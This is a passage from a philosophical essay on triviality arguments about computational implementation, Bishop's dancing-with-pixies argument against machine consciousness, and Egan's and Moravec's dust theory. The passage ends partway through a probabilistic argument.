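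This excludes the single-state automaton, which takes no work to map but is useless. It also counts against Putnam's mapping, which takes a lot of work and gives us no answers that we didn't already have. But more powerful mappings often take more work, so we need to know how much extra work a given amount of power justifies. An engineer can decide this from a budget, but someone who wants to know whether an object has a mind has no comparable way to decide. We could avoid a sharp limit by letting an implementation count for less as its mapping becomes more complicated, but we would also need to justify how quickly it counts for less.

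### Interchangeable states

Schiller's swapping constraint concerns the states that a mapping groups together. Two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if:

1. both map to that state, under a mapping that also covers what would happen with other inputs; and
2. swapping them would leave the organization of the system's possible future states unchanged, without any adjustment to the boundary through which the system receives inputs and produces outputs.

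Schiller's reason for the second condition is that a state with a certain role in a system should be able to fill that role whenever it occurs.

Putnam's rock does not meet this requirement. Its maximal states at 12:00:30 and 12:03:30 both have the label A. If the rock had been in the later state at 12:00:30, the light and air around it would still have been those of 12:00:30, so it would almost certainly have left the path that Putnam recorded. A minute later it would probably have been in a state with no label. The strong conditionals already exclude the rock for much the same reason.

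The clock and dial are a better test, because they satisfy the strong conditionals. Suppose we swap [1, 1] with [4, 1], both labeled A. The first leads to [2, 1] and the second to [5, 1], both labeled B, so the labels continue to match M's table until the clock nears its last position. The swap changes which exact physical states come next, but so does swapping two states of a laptop, since no two are identical down to the last particle.

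Schiller suggests that the original mapping of a genuine computer fixes how finely we should describe its behaviour, so small differences don't count. A defender of the clock could say the same about the clock's mapping. To exclude the clock, Schiller would need an independent standard for which physical differences matter, and the constraint was supposed to provide that standard.

The constraint is also hard to apply to systems made of different materials. Sprevak's example is a silicon computer and a device made of tin cans and string that perform the same computation. We can't swap logic gates between them, so Schiller applies the constraint only within a single system or between very similar ones. We therefore can't use it to determine when a human and a robot are running the same computation.

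Even a single brain changes over time. Schiller compares ageing to a jigsaw puzzle that slowly soaks up water. If all the pieces swell together, they still fit, but a swollen piece may not fit among dry ones. Similarly, a state of an old brain might not work in the young brain it developed from. After a stroke, different neural circuits may take over a task. Schiller replies that the old brain may be running a different computation, and that after a stroke the same computation may be running on what is in effect a new physical computer. This protects the constraint, but it requires a way to tell when one physical computer ends and another begins.

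### Equal information

Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarise the account of implementation in their 2024 book. They call it the robust mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Piccinini helped to write, gives three conditions:

1. For each value of each variable in the computation, some part of the physical system has states that map to it.
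2. The physical transitions match the computational ones.
3. Each physical state that maps to a computational state gives exactly as much information about the course of the computation as that computational state does.

The third condition, physical-computational equivalence, excludes most of the contrived mappings. For example, the rock that warms in the sun is mapped to an automaton that goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1. If we know only that the automaton is in state 0, we can't tell whether this is the first 0 or the second, but if we know that the rock's temperature is T+2, we can tell that it is the second. The temperature gives more information than the computational state does, so the rock doesn't implement the automaton.

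Putnam's rock fails the condition in the same way. A maximal state from the region s4 shows that the rock is in the fourth minute of its run, but the label A could belong to the first, fourth or seventh minute. The condition also excludes the clock and dial, which the strong conditionals could not exclude. The states [2, 1] and [2, 2] both have the label B, but the first shows that M came from A and the second that it came from D. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini use the condition in the same way against an argument modelled on Chalmers's, which they say provides only a "weak" computational description.

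Physical-computational equivalence is a more general answer than the others. All the constructions since Putnam's depend on a physical system that keeps information about its past that the computation discards. The recording box, for example, keeps every input, and Chalmers's copying system keeps its whole history. The equivalence proposal excludes all these constructions without limiting the length of mappings.

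But ordinary devices keep traces of their past too. The pointer's spring unwinds a little with each step, so its tension shows how many steps the pointer has taken. If the tension is part of the physical state, the pointer doesn't implement M either. Anderson and Piccinini can answer that only the pointer's position matters to this computation. In a reply printed with Miłkowski's *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, they explain that a physical feature may be irrelevant to one of a system's computations but relevant to another.

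If we may ignore the spring, a defender of Putnam may ask to ignore some details of the rock. If we treat "being in s1 or s4 or s7" as one value of a single physical quantity and ignore everything else, that value gives exactly as much information as the label A. Miłkowski thinks critics' attempts to get round the account by choosing the irrelevant parts to suit themselves look unpromising, because they would disturb the match in information. That is true if we start from ordinary quantities such as position, temperature and voltage, but not if any grouping of states can count as a quantity. The account therefore works only if physics determines which groupings count as quantities, and Hemmo and Shenker deny that there is any physical basis for preferring some quantities to others. Still, it is easier to defend a list of physical quantities that scientists already use than to judge each grouping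 separately.

Anderson and Piccinini add a requirement for what they call a strong description: an agent must be able to use the system to compute reliably with inputs of the agent's choice. The system itself must do all the computing, including any that would otherwise be done in encoding the inputs or reading the outputs. This requirement would exclude Aaronson's waterfall. They don't make usability a condition of implementation, however, because a machine could be too large for anyone to operate and still compute.

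They conclude that their account rules out even the weak claim that everything computes something. They think consciousness probably involves physical qualities as well as computation, so they do not offer the account as a defence of computational sufficiency.

### Content and function

Some philosophers hold that a physical state can be a computational state only if it represents something. Shagrir and Sprevak both defend views of this kind. On these views, Putnam's rock computes nothing because its states don't represent anything.

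Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* gives an example of why content might matter. Two physically identical machines receive the numerals "115" and "20" and produce "15". One belongs to a society that writes numbers in base 10, and it has correctly found the remainder when 115 is divided by 20. The other belongs to a society that uses base 13, in which the same numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18. Dividing 187 by 26 leaves a remainder of 5, so the second machine has not computed the remainder.

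Rescorla nevertheless rejects the general requirement, because an ordinary lift can follow its control program without representing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't seem to presuppose representation. For a theory of mind, the larger problem is explaining where the content comes from. If it comes from people who interpret the states, the theory presupposes minds. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, the rock's temperature represents the sunlight, so the rock's states have content too.

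Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account appeals to function instead. Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation* quotes Piccinini's definition of a computing system as a mechanism "whose teleological function is performing a physical computation". A teleological function is what something is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. A rock isn't for computing anything, so on this account it doesn't compute. The computation must also be medium-independent, which means that its rules can be stated without mentioning any particular material.

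This account explains mistakes well. If a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, we can say that it failed to add, whereas on a purely causal account it successfully computed some other function. But if functions depend on a designer or a history of selection, an exact copy of the calculator that formed by accident wouldn't compute, although pressing its keys would have the same effects. A believer in computational sufficiency would then have to say that an accidental copy of a brain doesn't compute either, so computation couldn't give it a mind. Miłkowski, who favours a mechanistic account, doubts that medium-independence excludes much, since physicists can describe even a hydrogen explosion in terms that apply to other materials.

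### Implementation as a primitive notion

Rescorla thinks the search for a definition is a mistake. Scientists use notions such as force, virus and interest rate without reducing them to anything else, and he treats implementation the same way. On his view, a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. The system must be able to enter the states the model specifies, and it must reliably follow the model's instructions, including those it would follow if it received different inputs.

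Rescorla illustrates this with an automaton for a lift. Its four states combine an open or closed door with the first or second floor, and its inputs are four buttons. An architect asks an engineer to build it. The engineer delivers a stationary box with a door, the right buttons and a red light that is on for the first floor and off for the second. The box has the same causal pattern as the automaton, so it implements the automaton on Chalmers's definition. The architect fires the engineer because the model requires a lift that moves. Putnam's rock is even further from implementing this model because it also lacks a door.

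*Implementation as Resemblance*, a 2020 draft, takes a similar approach by adding physical detail to the computation instead of restricting the mapping. The specification of a Turing machine, for instance, would include a tape and a head that reads and writes. A system scores a point for each specified feature it has, and loses one for each specified feature it lacks and for each relevant feature it has that isn't in the specification. The draft leaves open how high a system must score to implement the computation.

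These accounts work well for lifts and robots. But M's states are only labels, so no physical feature of the rock can rule them out. Rescorla's counterfactual condition excludes Putnam's rock but not the clock and dial. He concedes that for automata whose states we define only by their roles, his account needs the same extra conditions as everyone else's, such as naturalness or a uniform mechanism behind each transition.

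Computational functionalists would avoid triviality if they built physical features into the computation, as in the lift example, but they might then exclude the Martian or the robot.

Rescorla also holds that a model applies to the world only as part of a practice of using it. He denies that this makes implementation subjective. The words of a recipe also get their meaning from a practice, but whether a cook has added salt is still a matter of fact. The comparison seems fair for an architect's model. It is less helpful when scientists disagree about whether a new kind of system runs a certain computation, because treating implementation as primitive leaves them no further test.

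### Comparing the costs

The table compares the proposals, using M as the automaton.

| Requirement | Putnam's rock | Clock and dial | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mapping is cheap | Excluded | Probably allowed, since the labels follow a simple rule | Needs a choice of language and a limit |
| States with the same label are interchangeable | Excluded | Allowed, unless small physical differences count | Can't compare systems made of different materials |
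| Physical and computational states carry equal information | Excluded | Excluded | Needs a prior list of physical quantities |
| The states represent something | Excluded, if rocks have no content | Excluded on the same assumption | Needs a theory of content that doesn't presuppose minds |
| The system has the function of computing | Excluded | Excluded, unless someone builds it for that purpose | An accidental copy of a computer may not compute |
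| The model accurately describes the system (primitive) | Excluded by the counterfactual condition | Allowed without further conditions | Gives no test for disputed cases |

Sprevak thinks the triviality arguments succeed against the classical mapping account, on which a matching structure is enough for implementation, and that more sophisticated theories can defeat them only by making concessions. He welcomes the arguments because philosophers can use them to measure what each theory has to give up.

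He tentatively proposes pluralism about implementation to limit these drawbacks. A pluralist accepts different conditions for different uses of the notion. An engineer who tests a new material might require a mapping that takes little computation, while a biologist who studies errors in the brain might need an account based on function.

Pluralism makes the thesis of computational sufficiency ambiguous, because if there are several implementation relations, "anything that implements this computation has a mind" could be true for one and false for another. The clock and dial, for example, implement M in Chalmers's sense but not in Anderson and Piccinini's. A functionalist who accepts pluralism must therefore say which relation matters for having a mind, and justify that choice on grounds other than that the relation excludes rocks.

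## The dancing-with-pixies argument against machine consciousness

Several of the conditions that exclude Putnam's rock, including the strong conditionals, concern what a system would do in circumstances that never arise. In *Dancing with Pixies* (2002), Bishop, then a cyberneticist at the University of Reading, argued that what a system would have done in such circumstances makes no difference to what it experiences. If so, functionalists can't use these conditions to deny that rocks are conscious.

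The argument is about phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as what it is like to see red. It is a reductio ad absurdum, which means that Bishop assumes his opponents' claim and tries to derive something absurd from it:

1. A robot has experiences between the time we switch it on and the time we switch it off, and it has them because its computer runs a certain program.
2. During that period the robot receives one particular series of inputs, so its computer goes through one particular sequence of computational states. Going through this sequence is enough for the experiences, whatever the hardware.
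3. Under some mapping, any open physical system goes through the same sequence.
4. So any open physical system has the robot's experiences.
5. This is absurd, so running a program can't be what gives a robot experiences.

The pixies in the title are the little conscious minds that would then exist in every piece of matter. Bishop takes the second premise's claim about hardware from functionalists themselves. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described a computer made of toilet rolls and coloured stones, and a functionalist has to accept that this machine could have the same experiences as one made of silicon.

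### Why one run needs less than Putnam's theorem

Bishop illustrates the third premise with a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950. A wheel with three positions clicks round to the next position every second, unless someone applies a brake, in which case it stays where it is. The wheel's possible histories fork every second, because its next position depends on the brake. But once we know when the brake was on, only one history is left. We can match it to any device that keeps counting, such as the milometer of a car:

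| Second | Brake | Wheel's position | Counter's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | off | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | on | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | off | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 1 | 5 |

We let readings 1 and 5 stand for position 1, reading 2 for position 2, and readings 3 and 4 for position 3. The counter's readings then stand for the same sequence of positions that the wheel went through, although the counter has no brake.

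Bishop needs only one state for each step of one run, far less than the constructions that handle every possible input. The recording box needed a separate state for every series of inputs, and Chalmers's copying system soon needed more atoms than the universe contains. For Bishop, if the robot's computer takes a billion steps a second for an hour, a counter with thirteen digits is enough. The counter is also reliable because each reading causes the next, so the passing cloud that would disrupt Putnam's rock would not disrupt the counter. To extend the result from counters to ordinary objects, Bishop relies on Chalmers's concession that most physical systems contain a natural clock.

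Putnam claimed that the rock implements the automaton, and computational sufficiency would then give the rock a mind. Bishop claims only that the rock matches a trace, so he needs the further premise that matching the trace is enough for experience. Someone who accepts computational sufficiency need not accept that premise.

Bishop also discusses an objection from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that we can construct such a mapping only after the program has run. Bishop replies that we could run the robot again with exactly the same inputs. We would then know its states in advance, and a functionalist would still say that it was conscious. This reply works well for the counter, whose readings we also know in advance, but not for a mapping based on the exact states of a rock, which won't go through the same states again.

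Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing and mathematics at Keele University, raised another objection. Suppose an automaton recognises whether a string of letters belongs to a certain language. A rock that goes through the same states on one occasion hasn't recognised the string, he argued, because recognition involves being able to respond differently to other strings. Bishop allows that recognising something or understanding a language may involve this ability, but denies that experience does. So even if his reductio succeeds, it leaves open whether a robot could recognise or understand things by running a program.

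### Removing the unused transitions

The obvious reply to the reductio is that the robot would have behaved differently given different inputs, whereas the counter would have kept counting. Bishop answers this in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* by adapting one of Chalmers's arguments about qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

In Chalmers's original argument, surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with silicon chips that work in the same way. If silicon couldn't support experience, the person's experiences would have to fade or suddenly disappear. Yet the person would go on thinking and talking as before, and at a basketball game would sincerely insist that the players' uniforms looked bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the person's experience would stay the same. As Mogensen explains in *How to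 Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, this is one of two arguments Chalmers gives for organizational invariance, the principle that systems with the same fine-grained organization have the same kind of experiences.

Bishop keeps the robot's inputs fixed and changes its organization. The first robot, R1, has the full organization of a conscious system. It looks at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. At each fork in its run, we delete the transition that it doesn't take. In Turing's wheel, for example, we would replace "move on if the brake is off, stay if it is on" with "move on" for a second in which the brake is off. After enough deletions, the resulting robot, R2, can follow only one path. Every robot from R1 to R2 goes through the same states and says that the square is red.

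If R1 is conscious and R2 isn't, the experience must disappear somewhere in between. If it vanished at a single step, the whole experience would have depended on one instruction that the robot never carried out. Bishop dismisses this possibility, and a functionalist has little reason to defend it.

Bishop thinks it is no better to suppose that the experience fades gradually. At some stage the red would stop being bright, although the robot would differ from its predecessor only in lacking some transitions that neither robot was going to use. He says the experience would then depend on a non-physical interaction with parts of the program that never run, which he regards as a form of dualism.

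Bishop concludes that the experience stays the same, which is the only remaining option. R2 is then conscious despite having no unused possibilities, so the lack of them can't be what prevents a rock from being conscious.

Chalmers prefers the second option. According to Bishop, he objected that R1 is sensitive to its input, while R2 "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replies by imagining that damage to the camera's connection leaves a red square permanently in R1's frame store, the memory that holds the camera's image. R1 will now say "red" whatever is in front of it. But its program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should also be unchanged, like a person's hallucination of red. Bishop concludes that a system can lose its sensitivity to the outside world without losing experience.

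In a short response on his website, Chalmers accepts that a system cut off from its surroundings can be conscious, but says that the sensitivity that matters is between mental processes. A blind person still has this, because some of their mental processes would go differently if others did. The damaged R1 is similar, since it would report blue if someone changed the numbers in its frame store to those for a blue square, whereas R2 would still say "red". Chalmers finds it most plausible that an ordinary human and a blind human are conscious and that a humanoid programmed to go through one fixed series of brain states isn't.

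Chalmers also points out that his own argument depended on preserving the person's beliefs. Bishop's deletions plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs little by little, so it may never be a rational subject that is badly mistaken about its own experience. Its final "red" may be no more a sincere report than a recording is. So the fading isn't absurd for the reason Chalmers originally gave. Bishop can still object that transitions the robot never uses can't affect what it feels.

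### Whether only actual activity matters

This complaint assumes that experience depends only on what actually happens in a system. Philosophers often put this kind of claim by saying that experience supervenes on activity, meaning that two systems can't differ in experience without also differing in activity. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had relied on a similar premise in a 1989 argument about inert machinery. Klein, in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, summarises the difficulty for functionalists: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure."

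The premise is attractive because a feeling seems to happen at a particular time. A pain I have now shouldn't depend on a mechanism that stays idle until after the pain has stopped. The effects of anaesthetics also seem to support the premise. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. They therefore change what the brain does, and a drug that blocked only mechanisms that were going to stay idle would probably leave the patient awake. But this is evidence that activity matters, which functionalists accept, not that only activity matters.

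Bishop's charge of dualism is less convincing. A bridge's capacity to carry a lorry is a physical fact about its girders, even if no lorry ever crosses it. Similarly, an engineer who deletes an unused transition has to change the computer physically. A functionalist can therefore say that experience depends partly on what a system would have done in other circumstances, without saying that it depends on anything non-physical. The real disagreement is whether experience does depend on this, or only on what the system actually does.

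Chalmers admits that it may be hard to see how a mere sensitivity to other circumstances could affect experience, but he thinks the same is true of any physical property. In his view, the connection between physical properties and experience could have been different, so the relevant properties may well include dispositions such as the bridge's strength. This is a reasonable defence for someone who, like Chalmers, accepts special laws connecting matter and mind. Functionalists who identify experience with a computation can't appeal to such laws, and have more reason to worry about Bishop's premise.

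Klein tries to keep both the premise and functionalism. He proposes a dispositional theory of implementation, on which computing is itself a kind of activity, so experience could depend on both activity and computation. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that this reply to Maudlin and Bishop fails. If it does, functionalists would still have to choose between giving up the premise and accepting panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere.

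### From the stripped robot to the rock

Bishop's premise applies only to systems with the same physical activity, which R1 and R2 may have but a robot and a milometer do not. To extend the argument from R2 to the milometer, Bishop must assume that R2's experience depends only on its sequence of states. Whether that is plausible depends on how we make the deletions.

Consider the counter with two wheels, in which a press of the button flips the left wheel only if the right wheel shows 1. Suppose that the right wheel shows 1 at the second press, so the left wheel flips. We can remove the unused possibility in two ways:

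- We can make the left wheel flip at the second press whatever the right wheel shows. The left wheel moves as it did before, but the right wheel no longer has any part in making it move.
- We can leave the connection between the wheels in place and remove only the mechanism for the other case, so that the counter would jam if the right wheel showed 0. Everything that happens during the run is then the same as before.

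If we treat a whole robot in the first way, its parts follow separate schedules and don't affect one another. The result is close to clockwork, but we have removed causes that were at work during the run. A functionalist who thinks causation is part of what actually happens can say that the experience fades because those causes are gone, without giving any role to unused transitions. If we treat the robot in the second way, its activity doesn't change and its parts still act on one another in the same complicated pattern, so it is still nothing like a milometer.

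The second kind of deletion is a serious problem for Chalmers's strong conditionals. The robot no longer satisfies most of them, yet it is hard to believe that it feels nothing when all its working parts are doing exactly what they did before. Perhaps experience requires less than satisfying the strong conditionals, but it doesn't follow that a rock meets the requirements.

Functionalists could look for an intermediate condition. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that an unused possibility counts only if it belongs to a part that is active on the actual run. A part doesn't count if removing it would leave the present activity unchanged. This excludes Maudlin's inert machinery and systems that merely replay a trace. It fits the two-wheel example well, since the right wheel is active when it makes the left wheel flip, while the mechanism for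 the other case is idle. However, the proposal needs an objective way to divide a system into parts, and a defender of contrived mappings will ask why the division should favour wheels over groupings of a rock's states.

### Whether the conclusion is absurd

A functionalist could also accept that the pixies exist. Some philosophers are already panpsychists, although they usually attribute only very simple experiences to the basic constituents of matter. Bishop's conclusion is much stranger, because a rock would have the experiences of every conscious program at the same time, including the robot's experience of a red square and, under another mapping, its experience of a blue one. In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*, Bishop (2020) calls this a "vicious" form of panpsychism and rejects it because panpsychism has come to seem implausible.

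Implausibility alone is a weak reason to deny that rocks have experiences. We have no direct evidence that they lack them, because a rock that saw red would behave just like a rock that felt nothing. Our confidence may come only from our habit of attributing minds to things that move and respond.

A better reason to reject the pixies is that they would undermine the evidence for functionalism. An anaesthetised brain is also an open physical system, so under a suitable mapping it goes through the same trace as the brain of someone watching a sunset. If matching a trace were enough for experience, an anaesthetised patient would be having that experience and countless others, without being able to remember or report them. But one of our main reasons for thinking that experience depends on the brain's organization is that changes in the brain, such as those caused by anaesthetics, seem to take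 experience away. Anyone who accepts the pixies has to say that this evidence is only about memory and reports.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) make the related complaint that a theory of consciousness that can't distinguish conscious systems from rocks has failed to explain consciousness at all. This seems right, so functionalists do better to reject the claim that matching a trace is enough than to accept the conclusion.

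### Metabolism as an alternative

Bishop and Nasuto's paper combines the reductio with a positive theory. They agree with Alexander Lerchner that computation is a description that an observer imposes, and they argue that consciousness depends on metabolism, the chemical processes by which a living body maintains itself. On their view, hunger matters to an animal because its survival is at stake, while nothing matters in this way to a robot that engineers build and repair.

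They draw on several older ideas. The biologist Robert Rosen held that in an organism, unlike a machine, the activity of the whole produces and maintains the parts. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such self-production autopoiesis, and their standard example was a cell that keeps rebuilding its own molecular machinery. The philosopher Mark Bickhard explained how such a system could get things right or wrong by its own standard. On his account, a representation is correct if acting on it helps the system keep itself going.

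Bishop and Nasuto also cite two pieces of experimental work. In the first, Nasuto and colleagues grew rat neurons on an array of electrodes and used them to control a mobile robot, which showed no sign of agency or understanding. In the second, which is more recent, other researchers worked out much of the chemistry by which *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism without a nervous system, learns to stop contracting when something prods it repeatedly. We can't conclude much about consciousness from either result, because a small culture of neurons might lack experience for many reasons besides its lack of a body, and a cell's ability to learn doesn't show that it feels anything.

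The reductio gives the metabolic theory very little support. At most, it shows that going through the right computational states isn't enough for experience. The metabolic theory avoids the pixies because no relabelling of a rock's states will make the rock rebuild its own parts. But any theory that requires a definite physical feature avoids them in the same way, including Searle's view that consciousness depends on special causal powers of the brain, and even an implausible theory on which only objects containing carbon are conscious. We need other evidence to choose between these theories.

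A functionalist can also escape the argument by adding physical conditions. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) accepts that the triviality objection defeats a functionalism that allows any interpretation of a system's states, but argues that it doesn't defeat one that requires a physically real organization. Bishop and Nasuto discuss a similar view from Ryota Kanai, who says that a mechanism, unlike a map, doesn't need a mapmaker. They accept that the causes in a mechanism are real, but object that "the right organization" is an abstract type that many different systems could share, so someone still has to decide which systems belong to it.

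This objection applies equally to their own theory. Self-maintenance is also a type that many different systems share, and Bishop and Nasuto allow that a non-biological system might have it. They reply that each instance of consciousness is identical with a particular physical process. But that doesn't tell us which processes are conscious, and they can only answer that by naming a type. If self-maintenance can be a real feature of a cell without a mapmaker, so can a pattern of causes in a computer.

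The reductio also does not show that computation is irrelevant to consciousness. Chrisley, whom Bishop and Nasuto also discuss, compares functionalism to the claim that driving a McLaren is enough to win a Grand Prix. The claim is false, since a driver also needs skill and a good pit crew, but the car may still be an essential part of one winning combination. Similarly, a machine might be conscious partly because of its program and partly because of some other property. Bishop and Nasuto accept the logic but say that the physical processes alone would produce the consciousness, and that calling them a computation would only label them. That reply depends on their claim that computation is always relative to an observer, which the pixies argument does not support.

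## Dust theory and minds in any arrangement of matter

Bishop dismisses the idea that every piece of matter contains conscious minds, but some writers have defended something close to it. The best-known version is the dust theory, which the science fiction writer Greg Egan introduced in the novelette "Dust" and expanded into a novel. According to this theory, a mind exists wherever the right states occur, even if they are far apart and nothing connects them, so it needs neither a brain nor a computer.

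### The reasoning in *Permutation City*

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) is set in a future where clinics can scan a person's brain and body and run them as a computer simulation, called a Copy. A Copy of a man named Paul Durham wakes in a simulated flat in Sydney. His simulated brain runs seventeen times slower than a real one, but he can't feel this. He notices only when the original Durham calls him from outside and his voice sounds like a high-pitched squeak.

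Durham then changes how the computer runs the Copy. In one experiment, it jumps ten seconds ahead and works backwards through the states in between. In the most radical one, according to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, thousands of groups of processors around the world compute fragments of the Copy at scattered times. The Copy never notices anything. The reasoning that leads from here to the dust theory has seven steps:

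1. A Copy is conscious, whatever hardware it runs on.
2. It notices no difference if the computer runs slowly.
3. It notices no difference if the processors are far apart.
4. It notices no difference if the computer produces its states in scrambled order, because each state includes the memories that belong to its place in the sequence.
5. So the time, place and order of the states don't matter, as long as they all occur.
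6. In that case, no computer has to produce them. It is enough if they occur somewhere among the universe's events, under some way of reading those events.
7. There are enough events for every possible sequence of states, so every possible mind exists.

In *Attempting Immortality*, Farnell (2000) discusses the original novelette and quotes Egan's description of a universe "completely without structure, without topology", with no space or time. The events in this universe are the dust, and observers find themselves in an ordered world because their own experience joins some of the events into a pattern.

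The argument seems to move gradually, but the changes affect causation very differently:

| Change | Does each state still cause the next one in the Copy's experience? |
|---|---|
| The computer runs slowly | Yes |
| The processors are far apart | Yes, through the signals between them |
| The states occur in scrambled order | No |
| The states occur by chance in the dust | No, and no other process links them |

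Suppose the Copy experiences five states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but the computer produces them in the order 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. State 3 can't have caused state 4, because the computer produced state 4 first. Durham concludes that experience doesn't require cause and effect, so he can replace the computer with dust. Someone who thinks that experience requires causation can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

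### How to compute a later state first

Many readers objected that the computer couldn't have jumped ahead. The Copy's state after ten seconds includes memories of those ten seconds, and the computer can't produce them without working out what happened. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan concedes that the computer almost certainly couldn't find the later state without computing thousands of intermediate ones. A reader told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid. Egan doubts that anything similar would work efficiently for a human body, because Hashlife doesn't speed up every pattern and probably helps little with complex computations.

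He suggests a repair in which the computer first works through all ten seconds without storing the Copy's states in the ordinary way, which we call canonical. For example, it could write the numbers in an unusual code and jumble the layout of the body. It can then use the results to produce the canonical state for the tenth second before the others.

This makes the experiment possible but weakens the case for the fourth step. The disguised calculation goes through the ten seconds in the normal order, and each state causes the next. If the disguise makes no difference to experience, the Copy has already lived through the ten seconds before the scrambled states appear. Those later states might add no experience, and the Copy would still remember an unbroken ten seconds.

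Egan accepts that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's starting state determines what it will remember and report at the end, including that it noticed nothing, no matter how the computer carries out the calculation.

Durham later looks for evidence from the inside by planning to start a simulated universe in a Garden-of-Eden state, which no earlier state could have produced. If he can trace his past back to that state, he reasons, the dust contains only one history that explains his experience. Egan reports that the mathematician Yair Glasner found a flaw in this plan. By a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, a simulated universe of this type has Garden-of-Eden states only if some of its other states have more than one possible past. The automaton M illustrates the problem. No state leads to D, but both A and D lead to B, so someone who knew only that M was in B couldn't tell whether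 it had come from A or D.

### Moravec's version

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached nearly the same view outside fiction. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) starts with a simulated person in a simulated world. The person would not notice whether the program ran quickly or slowly, stored its data as electric charges or marks on a tape, or represented numbers in binary or Roman numerals.

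Moravec then argues that a process simulates a particular world if there is a way of decoding the process into views of that world. Some decodings are too slow to be practical, but a faster computer or an alien translator might manage them, so he proposes to accept every decoding that is mathematically possible. One possible decoding is a huge table that lists a view for every state of the process. With a suitable table, a ticking clock simulates any world we like, and the jostling atoms of a rock are a self-aware mind.

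Moravec notices that the clock is now unnecessary, since we could read the table at any speed without it. To explain how the simulated world can still exist, he adopts a form of Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of the physical world. On this view, minds are abstract patterns of relationships, and brains, robots and books only give us ways of viewing them. This goes further than the dust theory, because minds can exist without any matter. He also draws moral conclusions, including that an author who describes suffering only observes suffering that already exists.

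Moravec's reason for accepting every decoding is weak. Even if there is no sharp line between practical and impractical decodings, some can still be clearly one or the other, just as Everest is clearly a mountain although there is no sharp line between hills and mountains. A program that turns a weather simulation into pictures works on states that its author has never seen, whereas Moravec's table works only because it already contains every picture.

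Moravec himself makes much the same observation. He imagines a library of all possible books in alphabetical order, where a reader finds a book by choosing its first letter, then its second, and so on. Finding a book takes as much effort as writing it, so the library contributes no information. He says the set of all interpretations of a process is exactly like this library. He still maintains that characters in some of the books can appreciate their own existence, even though the library is worthless to anyone outside it.

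Dust theory requires a description of a conscious person to be conscious itself, even if no physical system carries out what it describes. Computational functionalism doesn't imply this, because an abstract sequence of states does not implement a computation.

### Whether causation is only correlation

In a 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, *David Chalmers on reality virtual worlds and the problems of philosophy*, Chalmers objects that the dust, like Searle's wall, lacks the causal structure of a computation. An ordinary computer simulation has this structure in its circuits, so Chalmers can treat simulated worlds as real without accepting the dust theory. He recalls that Egan defended a different theory of causation when they discussed the matter by email.

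Egan answers that the dust theory's central claim is that causation is nothing more than correlation between states. If so, the further causal link demanded between the Copy's states doesn't exist even between the states of a brain.

Many philosophers have held that causation is a kind of regular pattern. Even they usually require more than correlation, since a falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it, and they also require the pattern to hold across many cases. Suppose one of the Copy's states occurs in a distant galaxy and the next occurs near the Sun a billion years earlier. Events like the first don't generally go with events like the second. The two match the Copy's experience only because we picked them for that purpose, so they aren't correlated in any ordinary sense. Egan could reply that they follow a regular pattern under some description, but then he would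 need to show that every description is as good as any other. Lewis, who also based laws on regularities, denied this.

In *The Dust Hypothesis* (2009), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a different reason to doubt that minds require causation. He imagines that something destroys you and an exact duplicate appears elsewhere by pure chance. The duplicate would carry on your train of thought, and you might not be able to tell that anything had happened. He also mentions a person created by a freak quantum accident and an idea caused by a stroke. He is inclined to conclude that states with the right functional structure are enough for a continuous mind, even if they don't cause one another.

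These cases break only one or two causal links. The duplicate's thoughts still cause one another from the moment it appears, so its mind may depend on those remaining links. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument pointed out that a thin enough slice of someone dancing the Charleston might be identical to a slice of the Funky Chicken, in which case there may be no fact about which dance it belongs to. Similarly, a single instant of brain activity may not belong to any particular thought. Schwitzgebel allows the slices to be as long as we like. Longer slices make it more plausible that experience survives the gaps, but less likely that the universe contains all the slices.

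Schwitzgebel's version of the theory also requires much more of the dust. Each slice, such as a brain that forms by chance and lasts for a second, must be a real functional equivalent of a person's state, with the right dispositions. Most rocks contain no such slices. Schwitzgebel suggests that states this complex may occur only in coherent, brain-like objects, even in a vast universe. His argument therefore depends mainly on cosmology, whereas Egan's and Moravec's depend on a liberal view of which mappings count as implementations.

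### The argument from an orderly world

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, although he knows of no convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He thinks the best evidence against it is that our world is so orderly. He argues that if every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, there would be billions of times more arrangements in which observers saw chaos than arrangements with uniform laws.

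We can put this in terms of probability. Let D be the hypothesis that every such arrangement is real, and let O be the observation that I see an orderly world. By Bayes' theorem,

P(D | O) = P(O | D) P(D) / [P(O | D) P(D) + P(O | not D) P(not D)].

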